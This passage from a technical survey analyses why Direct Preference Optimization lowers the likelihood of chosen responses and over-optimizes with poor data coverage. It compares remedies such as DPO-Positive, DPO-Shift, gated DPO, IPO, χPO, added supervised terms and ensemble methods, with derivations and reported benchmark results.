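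Some decline in likelihood also follows from arithmetic. If the reference model wrote all the responses, their average log-ratio is −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which cannot be positive. The log-likelihood of the chosen responses can then rise on average only if that of the rejected ones falls at least as much. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument, also based on the KL divergence, that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. This is too strong, because the chosen responses became more likely in Razin and colleagues' lowest-scoring groups.

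Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT reword the chosen responses, and the reworded versions lost probability faster than the originals. For their own runs, this counts against a further defence, that the chosen response is only one wording among many and nothing is lost if its probability goes to paraphrases.

Whether a fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses matters also depends on where those responses come from. Yuan and colleagues point out that when a much stronger model or a human expert wrote them, as in many mathematics and coding datasets, the trained model should become more likely to produce them. When both the chosen and rejected responses come from a model still in training, it is less clear whether the chosen one should become more likely. A high likelihood is also not a sufficient goal, and Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in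 Direct Alignment Algorithms*, treat pursuing it too far as a separate problem.

### Remedies aimed at the gradient

Most remedies give the chosen gradient more weight relative to the rejected one. To first order, this lets the two gradients overlap more before the chosen response starts to fall:

| Method | The chosen response does not fall if G⁺·G⁻ is at most |
|---|---|
| DPO | ‖G⁺‖² |
| DPO-Positive, with the chosen response below its reference probability | (1 + λ/β) ‖G⁺‖² |
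| DPO-Shift | ‖G⁺‖² / f |
| Gradient-gated DPO | ‖G⁺‖² / γ |
| Normalized gradients | ‖G⁺‖ ‖G⁻‖ |

Here λ is positive, and f and γ are between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, with gradients of length 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2, the chosen response's probability stops falling once λ reaches 0.2β, or once f or γ is at most 0.83.

The method in the last row gives the strongest guarantee. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each response's gradient by its length before subtracting one from the other. The inner product of two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so a small step on one pair cannot lower the probability of its chosen response or raise that of its rejected one. Updates on other pairs can still do so, and the method must compute two separate gradients for each pair.

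**DPO-Positive.** Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, add a one-sided penalty inside the sigmoid:

L = −log σ( z − λ max(0, log(π₀(y⁺|x) / π(y⁺|x))) ).

DPO-Positive's penalty acts only when the model gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does. On a dataset of forum-post summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen responses' log-probability fell under DPO and rose under DPO-Positive. Pal and colleagues report better results with DPO-Positive than with DPO on a range of tasks, including MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions. They associate displacement especially with pairs that have a low edit distance, but Razin and colleagues did not find this association on UltraFeedback. DPO-Positive also did well on pairs with a high edit distance, so its usefulness does not depend on that explanation.

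**DPO-Shift.** Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below 1. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the two log-ratios to the reference, the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes β(r⁺ − f r⁻). Since m = r⁺ − r⁻, this can be rewritten as

β [ f m + (1 − f) r⁺ ].

The loss therefore directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, as well as a wider margin. With f above 1, it would reward a lower probability for that response. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

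A theorem in the DPO-Shift paper compares one small step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same policy. If the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses have a positive inner product on average, the chosen response ends the step with a higher probability under DPO-Shift than under DPO, by an amount proportional to 1 − f. In a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, 71.4% of test pairs had a positive inner product. The margin between the two responses is usually smaller than under DPO, and the theorem does not show that the chosen response's probability rises during the step.

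The benchmark results are mixed. On MT-Bench, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.44 with f = 0.95, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. The score for f = 0.95 is below those for both DPO and f = 0.9, so differences of this size may be noise. For Qwen 2-7B, f = 0.95 greatly reduced displacement, cutting perplexity on the chosen responses (a measure of how poorly the model predicts them) from 19.0 to 4.5, but the MT-Bench score was 6.88, the same as with DPO.

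**Gradient gating.** Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, replace the constant f with a gate γ that depends on how unlikely the rejected response has become:

γ = σ(α(q − τ)).

In the main version, q is the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the tokens of the rejected response, with α = 50 and τ = 0.1. The gate γ is 0.99 at q = 0.2, 0.5 at q = 0.1 and 0.007 as q approaches zero. It therefore keeps most of the push while the rejected response is fairly likely and weakens it where squeezing is worst. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with a threshold so low that γ never drops below 0.44.

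On Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi measured these average changes in margin and log-probability:

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO, main version | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The gate reversed the fall, but IPO achieved most of the improvement without a gate and with the same final margin. DPO's margin was much larger, so some of its extra displacement may come from having moved further. The size of the problem also varied by model, and in LLaMA-7B, ordinary DPO on the same dataset lowered the chosen responses' log-probability by only 0.06.

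With the gate, chosen responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The evidence that the responses improved is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' responses between 52% and 69% of the time, but the comparison used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

**Extended fine-tuning.** Ren and Sutherland keep the DPO loss unchanged but first fine-tune the model on both the chosen and rejected responses. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when DPO begins, which should weaken squeezing. Before DPO, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way won 47% of comparisons against one given standard fine-tuning, as judged by both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Mouiche and Bahi found less benefit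 on Pythia-410M, where the chosen responses lost 12.2 units of log-probability with the extra fine-tuning and 11.9 without it.

None of these changes to DPO gives a unanimous pair a finite minimum. The chosen response's probability cannot exceed 1, so its log-ratio has an upper limit, and the loss under DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift or the gate can approach zero only if the rejected response's probability does too. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge that their gate delays this but does not prevent it. Their mathematical results describe single small steps and do not establish convergence. The gate also makes convergence harder to prove, because γ changes with the policy while the gradient calculation treats it as a constant. The resulting update is generally not the gradient of the gated loss, so that loss may not fall at every small step and cannot automatically serve as a Lyapunov function.

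## The case that the data cover too few responses

A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of the responses a model could give. DPO fits its implicit reward on those responses, and the shared parameters extend it to all the others. The policy then moves towards responses with high implicit reward, including ones that no rater has compared. If the implicit reward is wrong on those responses, the model gets worse while its training loss falls. This is over-optimization, and it can happen even when every margin has a finite optimum.

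Suppose a model can answer a question in one, two or three paragraphs, and the reference gives each answer a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, which shifts probability towards longer or shorter answers. Raters compare only the one- and two-paragraph answers and prefer the longer one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, DPO fits an implicit reward that rises by 1 with each extra paragraph, and the policy's probabilities for one, two and three paragraphs become 9%, 24% and 67%.

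The data, the loss and the updates are the same whether the three-paragraph answer is one unit better than the two-paragraph one or five units worse. In the first case this policy is the exact optimum, and in the second the average reward falls by 1.4.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Researchers first measured this effect carefully for explicit reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to avoid the cost of human labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

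With d = √KL(π ‖ π₀) and fitted constants a and b, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, and R(d) = d(a − bd) for best-of-n.

The first formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The score falls back to its starting value when d is e times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. For best-of-n, the score falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

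Larger datasets gave higher gold scores. In one test, training the proxy for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, whereas a single epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. More training on the same comparisons could not supply the information the proxy lacked.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of forum-post summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss, max(0, 1 − z), gives no gradient for a pair once its scaled margin z reaches 1. They used seven values of β for each loss and model size, which gave 63 combinations and a wide range of KL divergences. GPT-4 compared each model's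 summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. A quarter of an epoch is only about 180 updates at the batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The team evaluated only a few evenly spaced checkpoints, so the true peaks may have come somewhat earlier or later.

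The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference at the same settings and began to over-optimize almost immediately. Larger models were less prone to over-optimization. IPO generally kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO or SLiC did, and the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so one small drop is weak evidence of a real decline. Stronger evidence is that win rates rose and then fell across losses and model sizes. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than any particular formula.

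Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio to the reference. Length explained more of the variation in the log-ratio for smaller models and for models that stayed closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features, as the policy in the paragraph example does. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the decline in win rate.

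Later work with newer models is less extensive. The same team saw similar trends when training Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports over-optimization in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on forum-post summaries and identifies training for two or more epochs as prone to it. That is much later than a quarter of an epoch, but these runs used a different model and trained only small matrices added to it (a method called LoRA). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes direct methods as still prone to over-optimization.

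A model can decline from its peak and still be no worse than when training began. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), offline DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 37.0%, although three rounds of on-policy training with another method reached 45.3%.

### How much coverage a guarantee needs

Coverage describes how well the sampled responses represent those a target policy would give. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with a coefficient,

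C(π) = E[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where the average is over responses from π and the reference π₀ generated the data. The coefficient is 1 when the two policies are equal and grows as π favours responses that are rare in the data.

When a method's guarantee is based on single-policy concentrability, the amount of data it needs to match a target policy depends on that policy's coefficient. When the guarantee is based on all-policy concentrability, the amount depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, even if the data cover the target well.

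Suppose the reference policy gives response A half the time and each of fifty other responses 1% of the time. A policy that always gives A has a coefficient of 1/0.5 = 2. One that always gives the same rare response has a coefficient of 1/0.01 = 100, the largest possible here. Since the data required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient, the all-policy guarantee requires 50 times as many comparisons as a guarantee that covers only the policy that always gives A.

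The extra data protect against rare responses that beat A by luck. In 1,000 pairs, each rare response is compared with A about ten times. If raters prefer A 70% of the time, a rare response still has about a 5% chance of winning at least six of ten comparisons. Among fifty rare responses, two or three will probably look better than A. A method that takes the estimates at face value will move towards those responses unless it has enough data on every rare response. A pessimistic method, which marks down uncertain rewards, can stay with A.

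Huang and colleagues place DPO among methods that need all-policy coverage. They distinguish over-optimization from ordinary overfitting because the policy chooses which responses to give, and the data may not show how good those responses are.

For language models, the all-policy coefficient can be extremely large. If the reference gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy that always gave this response would have a coefficient of about 10³⁰. No dataset could meet such a requirement, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee, though it does not prove that a particular run will fail.

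### A response missing from the data

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, the largest ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) instead of the average. Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant C for every policy in the class and every response. Under global coverage, if the implicit reward has mean squared error ε on responses from the reference policy, DPO's shortfall in the KL-penalized objective is at most of order C√ε.

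They show that a small ε guarantees nothing without global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference gives positive probability to two responses and zero to a third. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by the same amount s for both covered responses. Each then has e^(−s/β) times its optimal probability, and the third response gets the remaining 1 − e^(−s/β), which is 63% when s = 0.1 and β = 0.1. The mean squared error is only 0.01, and the preference loss is at its minimum because the error cancels from the margin. The KL divergence is nevertheless infinite, so the objective is minus infinity. IPO has the same weakness.

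A real language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, but a very small probability causes a similar problem. Let β = 1, and let responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2.2, 0 and −5. The reference model gives C a probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally between A and B. If it generates 10,000 pairs, C has about a 2% chance of appearing in at least one of them. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time.

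| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average reward | KL-penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.69 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Optimal | 0.90 | 0.10 | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mostly gives C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.33 | −4.3 | −16.4 |

The last two policies have the same loss, and no number of further comparisons between A and B would separate them.

Song and colleagues' analysis requires less coverage for RLHF. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the exact solution of the second stage cannot multiply any response's probability by more than e^(2R/β), so the data need to cover only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. With R = 5 and β = 1, the factor is about 22,000, and C's probability stays below 2.3% however inaccurate its score is. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

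This separation between the methods depends on the assumption that RLHF's rewards are bounded but DPO's implicit rewards are not. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give unlimited scores. They defend the assumption on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores but have no equally natural limit for a policy's log-ratios.

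*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* raises the further objection that DPO might never produce the policy in the counterexample. In a model with one score per response, DPO would not produce it, because gradient descent from the reference avoids such policies, as it avoids Fisch and colleagues' degenerate minima. In that model, a step on one pair makes unseen responses more likely only if the rejected response is currently more likely than the chosen one.

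Song and colleagues simulated 500 unrelated responses, half of them absent from the data, and saw the absent responses gain probability. Plain gradient descent could not cause this if each response had its own score and the reference was uniform. Its updates to the scores of the covered responses always sum to zero, so the total weight of those responses can never fall below its starting value. The simulation must have used a different reference, parameterization or optimizer.

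Shared parameters make the failure easier to produce. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on short sequences of actions, first on three demonstrations and then on a single preference pair. Training with DPO, IPO or SLiC moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, although the DPO results varied considerably between runs.

Extrapolation can also help. In another of Song and colleagues' simulations, 16 features described each of 100 responses, and the data covered 50 responses but not the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely. The covered responses varied along all 16 features, which was enough to determine the rewards of the other 50. When rewards depend on known features, the data don't need to cover every response as long as they cover those features.

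### When the model cannot represent the target

Even full coverage is not enough if the policy class is too limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO finds the closest reward its policy can represent, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the paper's three-response example, DPO lowered the average reward even though labels were unlimited and the reference was uniform, so that no policy could make any response more than three times as likely as the reference did. The example does not contradict Song and colleagues' bound, which is useful only when ε is small. The implicit reward in the example has a mean squared error of 1.04, worse than the 0.67 from rating all three responses equally.

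Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with RLHF more generally. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by the KL-penalized objective with the true reward:

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum. |
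| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO may not. |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may not. |
| No | No | They tie if both can represent the same rewards. Otherwise, either can win. |

Sampling new pairs during training does not always close the gap in the second row. When the two methods tie in the last row, online DPO can beat both.

Shi and colleagues argue that the second row is more likely than the third for models of the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy has to choose every token, so the policy must also encode how good the likely continuations are. Suppose that after a certain first token, 1% of the reference model's completions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The correct value for that token is β log(0.01e^(1/β) + 0.99), which is 0.54 for β = 0.1 and 0.02 for β = 1. The policy's target therefore depends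 on the reference model and the penalty strength β as well as on the reward.

This added complexity can also increase how much data DPO needs. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task whose reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order √(k log d / n), ignoring smaller factors, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. The reward model's advantage holds only for limited data, because d/n shrinks faster as n grows. Ignoring constants, the two expressions are equal when n = d²/(k log d), which is about 1.1 million comparisons for d = 10,000 and k = 10.

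Their experiments with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, matched these predictions. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, but online DPO won when they trained the whole policy and used a weak reward model. With datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

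### Telling the causes apart

Unbounded margins or likelihood displacement could also make quality fall, so a fall alone does not show that the data cover too few responses. Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall in policies that were never trained on a DPO loss, which shows that errors in a reward model are enough to produce this pattern. The same pattern in DPO could still have a different cause.

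Two of the 2024 findings suggest that unbounded margins are not the whole explanation. SLiC's loss is zero once the scaled margin reaches 1, yet SLiC over-optimized much as DPO did. The decline also began during the first epoch, before any run had trained on a pair twice. Margins could still have contributed, because a scaled margin of 1 means an unscaled margin of 100 when β = 0.01. Collecting many labels for each existing pair would test whether unbounded margins cause the decline. The loss would then have a finite minimum on pairs where raters disagree, while the set of responses stayed the same, so a decline that persisted would need another cause.

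Displacement is harder to rule out. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses and found that win rates again rose at first, then declined as likelihood fell further. Measuring likelihood alone therefore cannot identify the cause of the decline. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, a loss designed to resist displacement beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after two or more epochs. This suggests that displacement contributes, but the new loss also changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

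*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tests a version of DPO that reweights examples to correct for the mismatch between the data and the policy. With weak penalties, this version kept the policy closer to the reference and avoided over-optimization over two epochs.

A more direct test would have new raters compare the responses that become more likely after the peak with the reference's responses, then check whether an explicit reward model trained on the original pairs predicts the raters' preferences. If the reward model also scores the new responses too highly, the original data probably lack the information needed to judge them. If it correctly gives them low scores, the data contained that information and DPO failed to use it, which would suggest displacement or a policy class that cannot represent the reward. Repeating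 the run with a larger policy would help distinguish these two explanations.

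## Whether the reference penalty restrains the policy

The KL penalty in the original objective is meant to stop the policy from drifting to responses whose quality nobody has checked. DPO inherits β and the reference model from that objective, but its policies can still drift to such responses. Researchers disagree about how much the comparison with the reference restrains the policy, and they have proposed several ways to strengthen the restraint.

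### What remains of the penalty in the loss

The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it rises if the policy starts to favour a response that the reference almost never gives, even if that response is not in the dataset. Measuring the penalty requires samples from the policy, which offline DPO never draws. In the DPO loss, the reference appears only in the log-ratios of the two responses in each preference pair.

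Those log-ratios do provide some restraint. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not. For one pair in which a share p of raters prefer the first response, their result becomes

L = −(p − ½) z + D(z) + log 2.

Here D(z) is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z). D is zero when the policy has the same odds as the reference. The labels push the scaled margin up with a constant force of p − ½, and D pulls it back with a force of σ(z) − ½. The two balance at σ(z) = p, the usual optimum. If all raters agree, p = 1 and the push is 0.5. The pull is 0.493 at z = 5 and never reaches 0.5, so the margin keeps growing.

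This pull acts only on pairs in the dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL penalty with one that sums only over responses in the dataset, and shows that the derivation still leads to the same loss. The two objectives can nevertheless have very different optima. The restricted objective does not penalize lowering the probability of responses outside the dataset, so its optimum may give most of them zero probability.

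Solving a KL-penalized problem does not safeguard the DPO policy either. A lemma from Huang and colleagues implies that any policy with positive probabilities solves such a problem for its own implicit reward. That includes a policy that almost always writes nonsense, because its implicit reward is high for nonsense. The penalty helps only if the implicit reward is reasonably accurate on the responses the policy comes to favour.

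Some methods drop the reference. SimPO, for example, replaces the log-ratios with average log-probabilities per token. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) found that accuracy on grade-school mathematics could fall considerably after training with either SimPO or DPO, so keeping the reference in the loss did not reliably protect that skill.

### Finite targets

IPO, the squared loss from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, pulls each margin towards a target of 1/(2β). With one score per response, the loss therefore reaches its minimum at finite scores, even if the labels for every pair are unanimous.

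IPO's target margin is finite but can still be large. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 150. With β = 0.01 it is 50, which multiplies them by about 5 × 10²¹. IPO also gives every pair that was labelled once the same target, whether the true preference is 55% or 99%.

Fisch and colleagues propose reward distillation, which sets a separate target for each pair. They first train an explicit reward model and then fit the policy's scaled margin to the difference Δr between its two scores:

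L = (Δr − z)².

The targets are finite whenever the scores are finite. Developers can also apply this loss to unlabelled pairs, which broadens the set of responses the policy trains on. But the policy's targets then include the reward model's errors.

Both losses depend only on margins, so with two responses per prompt they still allow the chosen and rejected responses to lose probability together.

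In the experiments described earlier, IPO caused less displacement than DPO but also produced smaller margins, so it may move the policy in a better direction or just move it less.

### A heavier penalty on large ratios

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), from Huang and colleagues, changes how the loss measures distance from the reference. Let ρ = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) be the probability ratio of a response. DPO's implicit reward is β log ρ. χPO uses β(ρ + log ρ), so the scaled margin becomes

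β [(ρ⁺ + log ρ⁺) − (ρ⁻ + log ρ⁻)],

which the method clips to a fixed range before applying the sigmoid. The extra term comes from adding a chi-squared penalty, β times the policy's average ratio, to the objective. The KL term has to stay because the chi-squared penalty alone can produce probabilities of exactly zero, for which the DPO derivation fails.

The two functions of ρ, called link functions, agree for small ratios and differ enormously for large ones:

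| Ratio ρ | KL link: log ρ | Chi-squared-plus-KL link: ρ + log ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 104.6 |

Suppose β = 0.1 and compare a response at ρ = 100 with one at ρ = 1. The first needs a reward advantage of 0.46 under the KL link, enough to win 61% of comparisons, and 10.4 under the chi-squared link, enough to win 99.997%. A reward advantage of 1 allows ρ to reach about 22,000 under the KL link but only 8.8 under the chi-squared link.

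This matters because the data provide the least information about responses with large ratios. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives response A half the time and each of fifty others 1% of the time. A policy that always gives one of the rare responses has a coverage coefficient of 100 and a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6. If the implicit reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference's responses, and all the error falls on that one response, its reward could be too high by 1, since 1% of 1² equals 0.1². With β = 0.05, the KL penalty for always giving that response is 0.23, too small to offset the error, whereas the chi-squared penalty is 5.

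In general, if the root-mean-square error under the reference is ε, the average error on the responses of a policy with coverage coefficient C is at most ε√C. The chi-squared penalty is βC, so the error that remains after subtracting it satisfies

ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β),

however large C becomes. The KL divergence is at most log C, which grows more slowly than √C, so no fixed β gives a similar bound. This cancellation is the reason that χPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of the policy it is compared with and not on the worst-covered policy in the class. Ignoring factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class, Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall against any comparison policy by

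√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn),

where n is the number of pairs and C is the comparison policy's coefficient. Choosing β proportional to 1/√(nC) reduces the bound to order √(C/n). Since C is usually unknown, a developer who sets β without it gets the weaker rate C/√n.

Huang and colleagues also construct an example that separates the two methods. In one version, with 100 pairs, the reference gives response S half the time, X and Y 0.5% each, and various worthless responses the rest of the time. S has a reward of 0.5. Either X has a reward of 1 and Y 0, or the reverse, and the policy class contains one policy for each case. About 13% of datasets include neither X nor Y, so the data cannot identify the good one. If training picks the wrong case with β = 0.1, the two methods give:

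| Method | Probability of S | Probability of the bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO also lowers the probability of S, although raters prefer S to everything else in the data. Because the policy class is so restricted, what the policy learns about recorded responses carries over to unseen ones. Rashidinejad and Tian object that gradient descent would not update a response with no samples, which is true if each response has its own parameter.

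The guarantee's four main assumptions are that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy generated the responses, that the policy class contains the optimum of the new objective, and that differences in implicit reward stay below a fixed bound for every policy in the class and every pair of responses. For preferences that no reward function can represent, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

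χPO's protection against poorly covered responses depends heavily on the assumed bound on implicit rewards. In the earlier example with β = 1, the reference gives A and B half the probability each and the terrible response C one in a million. Under χPO, a policy that gives A 5%, B 0.6% and C 94% also attains the lowest possible loss on a 90/10 preference. This policy makes C over 900,000 times as likely as the reference does, so the assumption excludes it, but the loss contains no term for C. Clipping does not help, because it acts only on the recorded pair. χPO thus limits the policy to well-covered responses if the bound also holds outside the data, which a large network does not ensure.

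The guarantee can also fail when the data come from other models. For any number of pairs, Rashidinejad and Tian construct a three-response problem in which a poor response appears once and wins by chance. A response whose reward is 1 lower than its opponent's wins 27% of the time. As a result, with a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best available policy on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This holds for DPO and IPO at any penalty strength, and for χPO with β up to 1/3. In a second example, a good response loses its only comparison, and training makes an already optimal starting model worse. When the reference model did not produce the samples, the reference penalty does not distinguish well-sampled responses from rare ones.

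In experiments, χPO's clearest advantage is tolerance of bad settings. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize forum posts, with GPT-4o judging its summaries against a baseline:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

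The best results of the two methods differ by less than the standard error. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference at the same β, so a comparison at equal β favours it when the penalty is weak. Even so, a method that still works after a tenfold mistake in β is useful, because a developer may not notice the decline during training.

### An added supervised term

A simpler remedy adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses:

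L = −log σ(z) − λ log π(y⁺|x).

In 2024, Zhihan Liu and others derived a version of this loss from a worst-case argument. They looked for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the data. Swapping the order of the two optimizations turns the problem into DPO plus a supervised term on responses from a baseline policy. They suggested using the chosen responses for this baseline.

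The supervised term limits displacement directly. The DPO part of the loss starts at log 2 and cannot go below zero, so as long as the total training loss stays below its starting value, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall by at most log 2/λ. With λ = 1 this limit is 0.69, whereas Mouiche and Bahi measured falls of about 12 under DPO. The log-probability of an individual response can still fall further than the limit.

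Whether the supervised term also bounds the margins depends on the baseline. If it covers only chosen responses, the loss on a unanimous pair still has no finite minimum, because the rejected response's probability can approach zero. If the baseline is the reference model, the term also covers rejected responses and grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches zero, so a finite minimum exists.

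The disagreement is about coverage. The worst-case argument gives a guarantee under single-policy coverage, but it relies on swapping the order of the two optimizations. This step requires the class of rewards to be convex, meaning the average of any two rewards in the class is also in it. Neural networks do not generally meet this condition.

Huang and colleagues prove, with the same responses S, X and Y, that the guarantee can fail without convexity. When neither X nor Y appears in the data, the two candidate policies give every recorded response the same probability, so the supervised term is equal for both and cannot prevent the wrong choice. A strong penalty would limit the damage, so their full example adds a second prompt on which a strong penalty reduces reward by an amount that shrinks only like 1/log n. A convex class would also contain the average of the two rewards, which assigns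 0.5 to both X and Y, so the policy would gain nothing by choosing either over S.

The counterexample refutes the general claim that adding a supervised term makes DPO robust to poor coverage. It has only two policies and relies on an unlucky tie, so it does not show that supervised terms fail in practice. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the fall in refusals.

### Agreement within an ensemble

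Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into K separate subsets and trains one policy on each, with a slightly shifted sigmoid that makes the estimates more cautious. It then combines them by taking the minimum:

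π(y|x) ∝ min over k of πₖ(y|x) e^(−cₖ(x)).

The correction cₖ(x) puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale. A response gets a high probability only if every member supports it.

In the example with fifty rare responses, each of which was compared with A ten times and had a 30% chance of winning each comparison, about 2.4 won at least six by luck. If two members each see five of the ten comparisons, about 1.3 of the fifty will win a majority in both, so using two members removes almost half of the false winners. Adding more members removes more false winners but leaves less data to train each member on.

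The theorem assumes a finite table of prompts and responses, Bradley–Terry preferences, and policies with bounded implicit-reward differences. The shortfall then depends on single-policy coverage, and developers do not need to know which model produced the responses. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is useless for long texts. Even for one prompt with 51 responses, the bound needs 39 members to hold with 95% confidence, while the experiments worked best with two or three.

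Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose over the first few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best epoch, the win rates were:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
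| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Comparing each method at its best epoch is fairer than comparing them all after a fixed number of epochs. The advantage could still come partly from combining several models, which often improves predictions for reasons unrelated to coverage. Averaging the ensemble's members instead of taking the minimum would test this.

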